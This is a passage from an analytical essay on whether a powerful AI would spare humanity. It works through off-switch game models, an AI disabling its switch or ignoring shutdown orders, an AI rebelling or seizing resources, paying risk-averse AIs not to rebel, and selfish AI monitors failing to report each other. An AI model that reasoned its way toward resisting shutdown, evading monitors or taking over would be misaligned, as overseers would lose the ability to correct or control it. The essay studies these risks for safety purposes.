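Clark argues that the possibility of a human override lowers the expected success of any agent that doesn't expect the override to correct its mistakes. But a small chance of a small loss wouldn't justify much of a response, so there is reason to expect serious conflict only if the loss would be very large.

Yudkowsky and Soares think humans could threaten an AI by building another superintelligence, which might destroy the first AI or force it to share the universe's resources. They describe preventing this as urgent, with a deadline the AI doesn't control, which might even push a young AI into acting too early. They also expect an AI to prefer fast plans in general, since less can go wrong in a week than in a century.

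This can greatly increase what an AI expects to lose by sparing people. Greenblatt thinks that keeping humans alive would usually use well under a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually control. Suppose humans, if left alone, also had a one in a thousand chance of building a rival that ended up with half of those resources. The expected loss from that risk would be one part in 2,000, which is 500,000 times as much as a billionth. An AI that cared enough about humans to give up a millionth of its resources for them would leave them the sunlight they need, but it would not accept that risk.

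The AI could reduce the risk without killing anyone, though. People would need advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and probably years of work to build a rival AI. An AI that controlled the chip factories and large data centres could leave farms, houses and most power stations alone. Someone who thinks it would go further has to argue that people could secretly rebuild what they had lost, and that watching them would take more of the AI's resources than killing them. That might be true of an AI that had barely won a war, but it is less plausible for one with sensors all over the planet.

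The possible loss also shrinks over time. If people built a rival twenty years after the first AI had started to use the whole Sun, the rival might take only a millionth of the first AI's resources. A one in a thousand chance of that is an expected loss of a billionth, about the same as what the AI gives up by sparing people. The threat is therefore greatest early, when the AI is weakest and an attack on humans is most likely to fail.

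The problem would remain if there were several superintelligences. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a coalition that had already agreed on how to divide the resources would not want to divide them again with newcomers. Its members would all want to stop humans from building another AI, even if they agreed on nothing else.

### When an AI gains from human judgement

Human decisions can also help an AI. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an AI whose goal is to do whatever is best for a particular human, but which isn't sure what that is. The AI is considering an action and has three options. It can act without letting the human intervene, for instance by disabling its off switch first. It can tell the human its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the AI off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The human knows how good the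 action would be for her, but she can't write down everything she values.

Suppose the AI thinks the action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4. If it acts immediately, it gets 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If it defers to a human who never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the AI gets 6 on average. The 4 units it gains by leaving the switch alone are again the value of information, which here comes from the human.

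Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, if the human always chooses correctly, the AI never does better by bypassing her, and it does strictly worse if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

People do make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

The first term covers good actions that the human allows, and the second covers bad ones that she fails to stop. Deferring beats acting when 6 − 10e is more than 2, which means e is less than 0.4. With equal stakes on both sides, the AI defers when the human is less likely than the AI to be wrong, so a more confident AI tolerates fewer human mistakes.

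| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | AI defers if the human's error rate is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | Never strictly better |

An AI that is certain its action is good has nothing to learn from the human, and any mistake she makes can leave it worse off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what to do and the toddler can't tell whether it is driving well.

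The effect of human unpredictability therefore depends on its source. If a human tosses a coin to decide whether to press the switch, the AI can't predict what she will do and learns nothing from it. In the example above, deferring to the coin would be worth 1 unit, less than the 2 units the AI gets by acting. If she judges correctly, the AI still can't predict her very well, because it gives her a 60 per cent chance of allowing the action and a 40 per cent chance of stopping it. But her decision is useful for that very reason, since an AI that could predict it would already know whether the action was good.

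Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β (beta) means a less reliable human. If β is 10, she makes the wrong decision about 27 per cent of the time when the stakes are 10 units, but only about 0.7 per cent of the time when they are 50. If the AI's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ (mu) and standard deviation σ (sigma), then what it gains by deferring, compared with its next best option, is

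σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of being overruled

Responsiveness is how much more likely the human becomes, on average, to allow the action as the action gets better. The last term is what the AI would lose if its off switch were triggered at random. An uncertain AI with a responsive human has the most to gain from its off switch. The assumption about stakes is reasonable for everyday decisions, such as whether to pull a hand away from a hot pan. It is less convincing for decisions like whether to let an AI redesign the electricity grid, where the stakes are high and the right choice is hard to identify.

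An AI with no idea what people want can't do much for them, so developers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, too much uncertainty lowered the value of what the AI achieved, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers also assume that the AI can learn about the human's preferences only from the off switch. If it had other ways to learn them, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed and then decide for itself.

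### Does this protect people from an indifferent AI?

The AI in the off-switch game is trying to do what is best for the human. An indifferent AI whose goal is to make paperclips would learn much less from an off switch. People would press the switch when paperclip production threatened something they cared about, so the AI would usually learn nothing about whether its plan would produce more paperclips.

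People might still know useful facts that the AI doesn't, and an indifferent AI would have a reason to accept human control only as long as they do. For example, an engineer might stop a paperclip machine because she can see a crack in one of its bearings. If she uses the off switch mainly for such reasons, the AI would benefit from leaving it within her reach. That benefit would shrink once the AI had cameras on every bearing, and it would disappear if the engineer started using the switch to protect her town from the factory.

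### How often people are wrong, and how badly

A single error rate hides an important difference between two kinds of mistake. People can stop a good action or allow a bad one, and one of these may be far more harmful than the other. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the chance of error to differ between good and bad actions, and allow the AI to have any beliefs about what its action is worth. Their result implies that the AI prefers deferring to acting when

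P(bad) × average loss × P(human stops it) > P(good) × average gain × P(human wrongly stops it)

Suppose an AI is 99 per cent sure that an action will gain 10 units, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will lose 900. A human who can block the action misjudges it 10 per cent of the time, whether it is good or bad. If the AI acts immediately, it gets 9.9 − 9 = 0.9 units on average. If it defers to her, it gets about 8, because she usually catches the disaster. The AI therefore does better by deferring, even though she is ten times more likely to be wrong. An AI that sees a small chance of disaster can have good reason to accept human oversight, provided it cares about the disaster and expects people to notice it.

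Wängberg and colleagues describe a human who makes mistakes as a perfectly rational one who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for her. If the AI thinks this is happening, it has a reason to overrule her for her own sake. They also note that people may be too slow to make some decisions well, such as stock trades, where a millisecond can matter.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a blindly obedient robot with one that learns what the human wants from repeated orders and then does what it thinks is best. If the human sometimes gives bad orders, the second robot can do better, but only by disobeying, and it disobeys more as it learns. In the long run, it follows an order only if the order is the best available action.

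They ran simulations in which the robot had ten possible actions and the human cared about ten features of each. A human who made more mistakes eventually gained more from having a robot that could disobey. The gain took longer to appear, however, because her orders were less reliable evidence of what she wanted.

Everitt and colleagues report a debate about whether it is an advantage or a flaw that an AI's obedience depends on how uncertain it is about what people want. It is an advantage if the AI has learned correctly. An AI that knew people wanted to keep their drinking water would leave it with them even if someone mistyped an order to drain the reservoir. But if the AI had learned the wrong thing, it would disregard people just as confidently, and they could no longer correct it.

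### When the AI has the wrong picture of people

Milli and colleagues tested a robot that doesn't know about some of the things the human cares about. It was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than if it had obeyed every order. Suppose a gardening robot knows that its owner likes colourful flowers but doesn't know that she is allergic to lilies. Her order to dig up the lilies looks like a mistake, so the robot ignores it. A robot that considered irrelevant features as well as the relevant ones was more obedient.

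They suggest a trial period as a partial remedy. The robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its model of the human can explain them. If it can't, the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, this helped robots that were missing features and didn't harm those that weren't. The trial period might not catch a problem that appears only later, after the robot gains access to things the first ten orders didn't involve.

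*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a worse case, in which a programming error removes the AI's reason to listen to the human. CIRL is the cooperative framework behind the off-switch game. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is actually worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances, and only the human knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that programmers have typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, in which case the AI values the risky action at either 2 or 54.

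The faulty AI is still uncertain about its goal, but it thinks the risky action is better than the safe one in either case, so nothing the human says can change its mind. When she orders it to shut down, it carries on. Being unsure about its goal makes an AI listen only if it takes seriously the possibility that the human is right. There is a 5 per cent chance that the AI is faulty and the action is really worth −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since the AI can never gain more than 2, people would be better off not using it.

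People can do better if programmers hard-code the AI to obey shutdown orders. The human can then order the safe action first and shutdown afterwards, and gets 0.9 on average. But this stops working if the AI can avoid the situation in which she could give the order. Carey considers an AI whose reward for being shut down exactly equals what it would have expected to get by continuing. Even a trivial benefit, such as another use for the switch's hardware, can then lead the AI to avoid the switch.

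Later research has found more conditions of this kind. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses a human who communicates her preferences to an AI, which then estimates what she wants. If she isn't fully rational, the AI will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences, so a learning method that ignores uncertainty is dangerous. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI of this type will accept shutdown if four conditions all hold. They include that people never ask for shutdown when it isn't needed, and that the AI knows what they have observed. Neither of these two is likely to always hold when many people can reach the switch.

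An AI's expectations about people can influence what it does even if they are wrong. Everitt and colleagues describe designs in which an agent behaves as if a certain event, such as someone changing its software, will never happen. The agent plans for no interference from that event, however often it really happens, so it has no reason to prevent it. But it also has no reason to keep the equipment people use to make those changes in working order, and it might dismantle that equipment for parts.

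### Would a more capable AI simply predict people?

All this uncertainty might disappear as AI improves. A system that had read everything people had written and could watch what they were doing might predict them much better than they predict each other.

Even an AI that predicts people well could be caught out if it has to predict many of them. Suppose a thousand laboratories could build a rival, and the AI's prediction about each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, there is about a 63 per cent chance that it is wrong about at least one laboratory. People can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. If an inspector rolls dice to decide which data centre to visit, the AI can't predict the choice by studying the inspector. People will probably also have AI advisers, which may be harder to predict than the people they advise.

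Better prediction would still reduce the uncertainty, which could be good or bad for people. Suppose one of twenty towns is going to cut an AI's power supply, and the AI would lose 60 units. If the AI has no idea which town it is, its expected loss from each is 3 units. Whether it takes control of a town depends on how many units it would lose by doing so.

| Cost of controlling a town | If the AI can't tell the towns apart | If it knows which town is the threat |
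| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 units | It controls all twenty | It controls one |
| 4 units | It controls none | It controls one |

In the top row, better prediction saves nineteen towns from losing their independence for no reason. In the bottom row, the town that plans to cut the power was safe only because the AI couldn't identify it. Better prediction generally helps harmless people but exposes those who intend to resist. Someone who wants humanity to keep the ability to switch off a dangerous AI might therefore not want the AI to predict everyone perfectly.

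People could still threaten an AI's goals even if it could predict them perfectly. An AI that knows its operators will switch it off on Friday has more reason to act than one that faces a 5 per cent chance of shutdown. A fully predictable plan to build a rival AI could still divide the universe's resources, though the first AI would know when to expect it. The AI might prefer predictable people because it could prepare for them with fewer resources, but they would still interfere with it.

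An AI that could predict people would also have less reason to consult them. In the off-switch game, an AI defers to a human because it can't be sure what she will answer. If it could predict her answer, it could act on that answer without letting her control the switch. This would be fine for people as long as the prediction was right and the AI wanted what they wanted.

### Would a risk-averse AI prefer agreement to conflict?

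A risk-averse AI dislikes not knowing what people will do, but fighting them is also risky. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that developers should train AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that even an AI with the wrong goals would rather accept a modest payment than rebel.

Their argument starts from how expensive it would be to pay off a risk-neutral AI. If it thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make it cooperate. A risk-averse AI gains less from each additional unit, so a small but reliable payment can be worth more to it than a risky attempt to get everything. Their main example gives an AI with w dollars a utility of

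u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The utility is 0 when the AI has nothing and gets closer and closer to 1 as it gets richer, but never exceeds 1. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of winning a rebellion and gets nothing if it loses. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep their promise to pay x dollars. It prefers to cooperate when

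0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This holds once x reaches about $394. If the AI discounts future payments by 10 per cent a year, that is equivalent to paying it roughly 10 cents a day. The same formula gives the smallest offer in other cases.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Smallest offer that is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90% | About $82 |
| 50% | 51% | About $394 |
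| 90% | 95% | About $295 |
| 99% | 95% | None |

The AI compares how likely it is to be paid with how likely it is to win, and the size of the prize hardly matters. In the bottom row, even an offer of the entire universe would not be enough. Forethought accepts that very powerful AIs might be too confident of victory to be worth paying. Weaker AIs would have more doubts, since an apparent chance to rebel might be a test. They could also help people prepare for the stronger ones.

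How risk-averse the AI is also matters. An AI far more risk-averse than the one in the example would be even less likely to rebel, but it might steal small amounts when it was nearly sure of success. For example, it would prefer a 99 per cent chance of getting away with $10 to a 51 per cent chance of $394. An AI ten thousand times less risk-averse would need about $3.94 million instead of $394, which might still be affordable if its work were valuable enough.

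Forethought considers the objection to this proposal that human unpredictability gives the AI an extra reason to rebel, and concludes that this reason is extremely small and that a slightly higher payment would outweigh it. Suppose the AI wants paperclips and will spend its wages on making them. What people do in the next century could raise or lower paperclip production in ways the AI can't foresee. Taking over could remove that uncertainty, which a risk-averse AI would value.

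We can see why in a simple version of the problem. The AI's shortfall is the distance between its utility and 1. An AI with nothing has a shortfall of 1, and one with $394 has a shortfall of about 0.02. Suppose that as long as people are in charge, their unpredictable behaviour is equally likely to add or subtract $50 worth of paperclips. With this utility function, that unpredictability multiplies the AI's average shortfall by about 1.13, whether or not the AI has been paid.

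- If it cooperates, its average shortfall rises from just under 0.5 to just under 0.564.
- If it rebels, its average shortfall rises from 0.5 to about 0.564, all of it from the half of cases in which it loses.

Cooperating is still slightly better than rebelling. The AI would be better off if people were more predictable, but it can remove the uncertainty only by winning, and it would then have so much that gaining or losing $50 would make no noticeable difference. A failed rebellion leaves it as exposed to people's behaviour as cooperation does, but without its wages. This result depends on the shape of the AI's utility function. An AI whose satisfaction rose with the square root of its resources would much prefer a 50 per cent chance of the universe to $394, however people behaved.

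Risk aversion could also backfire if the AI cared about the wrong things. Forethought imagines a risk-averse AI that values only human welfare and might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out even a tiny risk of a worse fate. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare without limits.

Researchers have begun to test whether they can train language models to be risk-averse. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a method that uses a written description of the desired character, with no labelled examples. The method matched or outperformed the other methods tested at making models risk-averse. There was also evidence that risk-aversion training changed other behaviour relevant to safety, so developers would have to check for such changes.

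A harder problem is that developers can realistically train models only on small gambles, whereas people need protection from an AI that is considering an enormous one. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) used several methods to make Qwen3-8B, a small language model, choose cautiously when little was at stake, and studied whether the caution carried over when the stakes were enormous. An experiment like this can show how a model answers questions about enormous gambles, but not how an AI would behave if it had a real opportunity to take over, which nobody can safely offer it as a test.

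## Could trade, law or the cost of conflict make sharing pay?

Forethought's proposal would pay an AI for not rebelling. An AI might also pay people for work that serves its goals. If their work is worth more to it than the land and energy they need to keep working, it has a reason to leave them those resources, even if it is indifferent to them.

### Comparative advantage

A lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still hire one, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative you give up. Whoever can do a task at the lower opportunity cost has the comparative advantage in it, even if someone else does it better.

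In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) applies this idea to human work alongside AI. He accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. His example compares a human doctor with an AI that has a fixed amount of computing power.

| | Value of one hour as a doctor | Value of one hour as an engineer |
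| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Human | $200 | $50 |

The AI is five times as good as the human doctor at seeing patients. But if it sees the patient while she does the engineering, they produce $1,050 between them ($1,000 from the AI and $50 from her), and if they swap, they produce $2,200. It therefore makes sense to leave the patient to her. The $50 is an illustration, since Smith says only that the doctor's other work would be worth much less.

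This works because computing power is limited. The AI can't use the same chips for engineering and for seeing the patient at the same time, and the doctor doesn't need chips at all. Some readers told Smith that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. He replied that a society with far more computing would also be far richer and would have more valuable uses for it, so the AI would always have something better to do than the least valuable tasks. People in such a society might pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

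Comparative advantage tells us who should do which task, but not whether the doctor's pay will buy enough to eat.

### When the energy that feeds people could run more AI

Smith grants an important exception for energy, because people and AI both need it, whereas people don't need chips. If anyone with enough energy can produce more AI, then AI will bid up the price of energy to whatever AI can earn by using it.

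A worker might need 50 kilowatt-hours a day for food, heating and everything else, and do work worth $200 a day. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy costs $10. If an AI could earn $10 from each kilowatt-hour, the price would rise towards $10. At $10, the same energy would cost $500, and the worker's daily wage would buy only 20 kilowatt-hours. The worker would still have a comparative advantage in something, and someone might still offer them a job, but they couldn't live on the pay.

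Like Soares, Smith compares people to horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things but needed caretakers and stables on expensive city land. Once cars arrived, that land and labor were worth more in other uses. Markets have also diverted necessities from people. Smith mentions the Colorado River, where farming businesses use most of the water and households sometimes run short, and a famine in India in the late 1800s that cash crops may have worsened.

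He doubts that AI would go this far. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices haven't changed much, so something other than energy seems to limit the supply of computing. He also expects governments to tax AI or restrict its energy use before people starve. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he called for some legal limits on data centres to keep them from taking too much of the land and energy people need.

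But Smith assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and he lists an AI that demands ownership for itself as a separate worry. A government can tax the owner of a data centre because it can fine or imprison them. If the AI owned the data centre, the government would need a way to make the AI pay.

### Losing resources without violence

An AI could deprive people of resources without breaking the law. Mohseni cites economists who find that once machines can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work. For example, if 50 cents' worth of computing can do an hour of bookkeeping, no employer has a reason to pay a bookkeeper more than 50 cents an hour.

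This could happen suddenly. Smith describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages can soar while a few tasks still require people. When machines take over the last of these, wages collapse, though not to zero. High wages would therefore be little evidence that people could still afford land and energy a few years later.

People who own property are in a better position than people who live on their wages. If a data centre operator offers a landlord five times the current rent, the landlord gets richer and the tenant loses their home. Humanity as a whole could receive huge payments for its land while many people went hungry.

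Governments could redistribute the money, but they might have less reason to. According to Mohseni, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thinking. Automation would remove that reliance. Mohseni sees a similar pattern in states that depend little on their citizens' taxes, which tend to be less accountable to them. A government that got most of its money from data centres might not step in as readily as Smith expects.

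### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humanity often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks they mistake the reason, which is that we can't tell ants what we want or what we would give them in return. Ants could do many things for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or finding leaks underground. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for around $5 a day. We can't get this work by force, which would only let us kill the ants and take their dirt.

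An AI could talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't apply. Even someone with no useful skills could agree to get out of the way. If ants understood us, we might offer them honey in the garden to leave the house, since that would be easier than killing them.

But payments of this kind depend on how hard the other side is to remove. If it takes $20 to clear ants from a house, you might give them up to $20 worth of honey to leave. If a new spray can clear them for 10 cents, the ants can't expect more than 10 cents' worth. The ants also have a garden to go to, whereas people might have nowhere to go if an AI wanted the whole Earth.

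Grace accepts that an AI may eventually be able to do everything people can, whereas we can't do everything ants can. People would then be less useful to the AI than ants could be to us if we could talk to them. She argues only that AI could become very powerful before it reaches that point.

### Unequal partners in nature

In biology, mutualism is a relationship between species that benefits both. Mohseni notes that partners can keep each other from cheating only if each can withhold something the other needs. Bean plants, for instance, feed bacteria in their roots in exchange for nitrogen, and can give less to bacteria that stop supplying it.

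Some unequal partnerships have lasted. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, descend from free-living bacteria. They have survived inside other cells for more than a billion years, although most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus, which now controls them. But a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work.

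Domesticated animals survive because people need them, but people also control how they live and breed. A farmer gives a dairy cow food and shelter, but also decides whether she has calves. Mohseni points out that in a similar relationship with AI, humans would be the domesticated partner, which is not the kind of partnership people hope for.

### Mohseni's bargaining model

Mohseni asks when an indifferent AI and humanity could make a deal that leaves both better off than they would be without each other. As in his bound on how much concern an AI needs, resources total one unit. People get a share x, and the AI keeps 1 − x. The AI's output per unit it keeps is again k, but here k assumes that the AI has enough human help.

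An AI's independence, θ (theta), is the share of its output it could produce if people supplied nothing. An AI with an independence of 0.6 that took everything would produce 60 per cent of what it could have produced with human help.

If it works with people, the AI produces k(1 − x). If it takes everything and works alone, it produces θk. It therefore gains from a deal only when

x < 1 − θ

A goal-directed AI will give people at most the fraction of its output that depends on them. Its capability, k, doesn't affect this fraction, because a more capable AI gains more from human help but could also do more alone.

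People, for their part, need enough to be as well off as before AI. Mohseni measures their welfare as

1 − e^(−sx)

Here s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1. If AI raises s to 4, people are as well off as before when their share x satisfies 4x = 1, so they need a quarter of the resources. (Mohseni's figures use an s of 3, so people need a third.) The AI will give up less than 1 − θ of the resources, where θ is its independence, so exchange can protect people only if θ is below 0.75. This assumes that people can keep working with a quarter of the resources or less.

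| AI's independence | Upper limit on the human share | Human welfare at that limit, compared with before AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% | 137% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 111% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 52% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The limit of 0.75 depends heavily on how much people need. If s rose to 100, they could manage with 1 per cent of the resources, and trade could protect them until the AI was 99 per cent independent. But a fully independent AI that was indifferent to people would gain nothing from leaving them even a tiny share.

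### What happens if there is no deal

The table shows the most that people could get. How much they get depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side would have if they failed to agree. For people, this can be much worse than life before AI, since they might lose land and energy in a fight or by being outbid.

Suppose humans would lose half their earlier welfare by refusing a deal. An AI with all the bargaining power only has to offer them enough to match that outcome, which is about 9.5 per cent of the resources when s is 4. They need 25 per cent to be as well off as before, but they wouldn't get that by refusing. This can happen even if the AI depends on them completely. A peaceful deal that both sides accept can therefore leave people worse off than if AI had never existed.

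Mohseni tested more than 16,000 combinations of capability, independence, bargaining power and other settings. An indifferent AI and humanity could both have gained from a deal in 62 per cent of them, but because of the AI's bargaining power, both did in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose for the settings, and he warns that they aren't probabilities.

Conflict can also be costly for the AI. In the model, γ (gamma) is the output it would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of what it could produce with all resources and full human help. People can be better off than before AI only if

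share they need < (1 − θ) + γ

If the AI has no concern for people and expects no interference from them, this comparison is nearly the same as the one for the hydroelectric dam. The right side is the sum of what people contribute and what the AI would lose by taking their resources.

If the AI is fully independent, people contribute nothing to its output, so it would leave them a quarter of the resources only if γ, the fraction of its potential output it would lose in a conflict, is greater than 0.25. If the AI could produce 100 units and people could do 30 units of damage, γ is 0.3, and the AI might leave them a quarter. If its capability then rises tenfold and people can still do only 30 units of damage, γ falls to 0.03, and the AI would leave them less than 3 per cent. Mohseni expects γ to fall as AI becomes more capable. But some kinds of damage would grow with the AI. For example, cutting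 the only power line to a data centre does more harm when the data centre produces more.

A relationship that rests only on the threat of damage isn't mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people didn't exist.

### Taking everything or taking less

People also have to be willing to carry out their threats. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) considers a superintelligence that is indifferent to people and wants some zinc they own. If it steals the zinc, people can punish it, for instance by cutting off its electricity. But they will do so only if punishing it is less bad for them than letting it keep the zinc. Suppose letting it keep the zinc would leave them 20 units worse off. If punishing it would leave them 15 units worse off, the threat is credible and the AI buys the zinc. If punishing it would leave them 30 units worse off, the AI can steal the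 zinc and expect no punishment.

Thompson then makes people weaker in several ways.

| People's position | What a patient AI does |
| --- | --- |
| They can credibly punish theft | Trades |
| They can't punish it, but they can move to a rival AI's territory | Takes little enough that they stay |
| They can't punish it or leave | Takes a regular share, like a tax |
| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance for zinc they haven't mined yet |

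The AI takes less than everything because people who lose everything will produce much less next year. For example, it could take 100 units this year and 10 in every later year, or it could take 40 every year. If it values next year's zinc at a fraction d of this year's, it takes the smaller amount when

d × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40

This holds when d is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it could back itself up and last indefinitely. He warns that training AIs to be short-sighted could backfire, because a powerful AI that cared only about the near future would have more reason to take everything at once.

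When the AI has only one chance to steal, people can protect themselves by producing just enough for their own needs. Stealing so little isn't worth the effort, so a patient AI pays them in advance to produce more. In the model, people act as one, but in reality millions of miners and farmers would all have to limit their output, even though each might want to produce a little extra.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival, and the AI is impatient. This is reassuring about total confiscation, but not about freedom or fair trade. In the two middle rows, the AI never trades, because taking a moderate amount is always more profitable than paying. Thompson accepts that his argument also covers slavery, and says a patient owner would provide healthcare and education if doing so raised output enough.

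His model also assumes that the AI wants what people produce. The result depends heavily on this, as we can see by giving the AI robots that can run the mines after it takes them. If the robots produce 35 units a year instead of 10, the AI has to value next year's zinc at at least 92 per cent of this year's to hold back. If they produce 40 or more, the AI does better by taking the mines, however patient it is. Mohseni's model has the same problem, because human work protects people only while the AI can't replace it.

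Thompson discusses a self-sufficient AI only briefly. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might pollute, and that people could bribe it to pollute less. They would be willing to pay more if the pollution were worse, but a bribe would work only if they had something the AI wanted.

### More than one AI

Mohseni shows that when several AIs compete for people's help, the human share rises, but never above what people contribute. Suppose two AIs each produce 100 units with human help and 90 without it. They outbid each other until people get 10 per cent of the resources. The winner then keeps 90 units, the same as the loser, so neither would offer more. A third AI doesn't change this. Several copies of one model might also bargain together instead of competing.

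Competition among people has the opposite effect. If an AI can buy the same chips from several countries, each country has to undercut the others until it gets no more than it would have had without a deal. A country that is the only source, or a group of countries that sell together, can ask for much more.

The benefits may then go to only a few people. In one of Mohseni's calculations, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI needs. Even if the AI is indifferent to them, the elite stay better off than before AI until it is 92 per cent independent. Everyone else already needs the AI to care about people when it is only half independent. The two groups differ because Mohseni assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. When he gives them the elite's figures, they don't need the AI's concern at half independence either.

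### Would selfish AIs spread?

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so some versions become more common than others. Mohseni assumes that each version grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. A generous version that leaves people a quarter of its resources keeps 0.75 units for every one a selfish version keeps. If selfish AIs start with 1 per cent of the resources and nobody punishes them, they hold more than half of the resources after 16 rounds.

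Punishment can prevent selfish AIs from spreading if the average penalty for selfishness is larger than the share of resources that generous AIs give away. For example, generous AIs might give away 25 per cent. If monitors catch 60 per cent of selfish AIs and confiscate half their resources, the average penalty is 30 per cent and selfish AIs die out. If monitors catch only 40 per cent, the average penalty is 20 per cent and selfish AIs spread. Customers who leave a selfish AI, or developers who retire it, can have the same effect as a fine.

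If the monitors are AIs too, detection gets worse as selfish AIs become more common, since a selfish monitor won't report the others. If generous monitors catch 90 per cent of selfish AIs and the penalty is still half their resources, selfish AIs die out when they start below about 44 per cent of the population and take over when they start above it. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

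Even if every AI cares about people to some degree, each would rather let another AI support those people, just as housemates who all like a clean kitchen may each wait for someone else to clean it. The AIs that care most give the most, so they grow more slowly and control a shrinking share of resources.

The effect of selection depends heavily on how much generous AIs give up. If sparing people takes only a billionth of an AI's resources, selfish AIs gain a billionth on generous ones in each round, and would need about 700 million rounds to double their relative size. Selection is therefore a serious threat to people on a crowded Earth, but it hardly affects Christiano's point that competition wouldn't eliminate kindness that takes so few resources.

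### What the model assumes

Mohseni proves what follows from a given level of independence, bargaining power and so on. He doesn't prove how those levels will change. He assumes that as AI becomes more capable

- it needs people less,
- people can do it less damage relative to its output,
- it can drive a harder bargain, and
- people lose more if there is no deal.

His argument that an AI would eventually need to be almost perfectly aligned also assumes that its goal is insatiable, and the selection result assumes that versions spread faster when they keep more resources.

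The assumption that an AI would become independent of people is plausible but not certain. It would become independent if it could do all human work and if robots could build and supply its chips without human help. But new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case the AI might always need them. Mohseni recommends tracking both AI's capabilities and how much of the labour, chips and power behind it still requires people.

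### Could law protect people?

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that we should care less about whether AIs share our values than about whether everyone accepts the same law. As Mohseni describes this view, people could live on retirement income from their property even if AIs did all the work. The AIs wouldn't have to care about people as long as courts could make them pay what they owed, as courts now do with tenants who owe rent.

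The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property. An AI that can legally keep what it earns has something to lose by breaking the law, and it can trade with people repeatedly. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs from their argument, which might not need anything from people and might be able to attack them without risk.

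Mohseni replies that these rights keep an AI trading only while it values trade more than breaking the agreement. An AI that gains 10 units a year from trade, and values each year's gains 10 per cent less than the previous year's, would value its future trade at 100 units. It wouldn't give that up to seize property worth 60. If robots reduced its gains to 5 units a year, its future trade would be worth only 50, and it would take the property.

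A law could still protect people if somebody enforced it, but people can't enforce it against an AI they have no power over. The enforcer would have to be another AI or something built into the AI itself. Mohseni concludes that law doesn't remove the need for alignment, because somebody still has to make sure the enforcer protects people.

This is a good reply if the enforcer would protect people only out of concern for them, but AIs might enforce property law for their own sake. Suppose ten AIs with different goals rely on the same law to keep the peace among themselves. If they confiscated everything people own, each AI would gain half a unit. But if doing so also raised the chance of a war between them by 1 percentage point, and each would lose 60 units in that war, each would lose an average of 0.6 units, more than it gained. All ten would then be better off respecting human property,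 even if none of them cared about people. In Mohseni's terms, law would raise the cost of conflict, and if people needed only a tiny share of the resources, a small increase could be enough to make sharing worthwhile.

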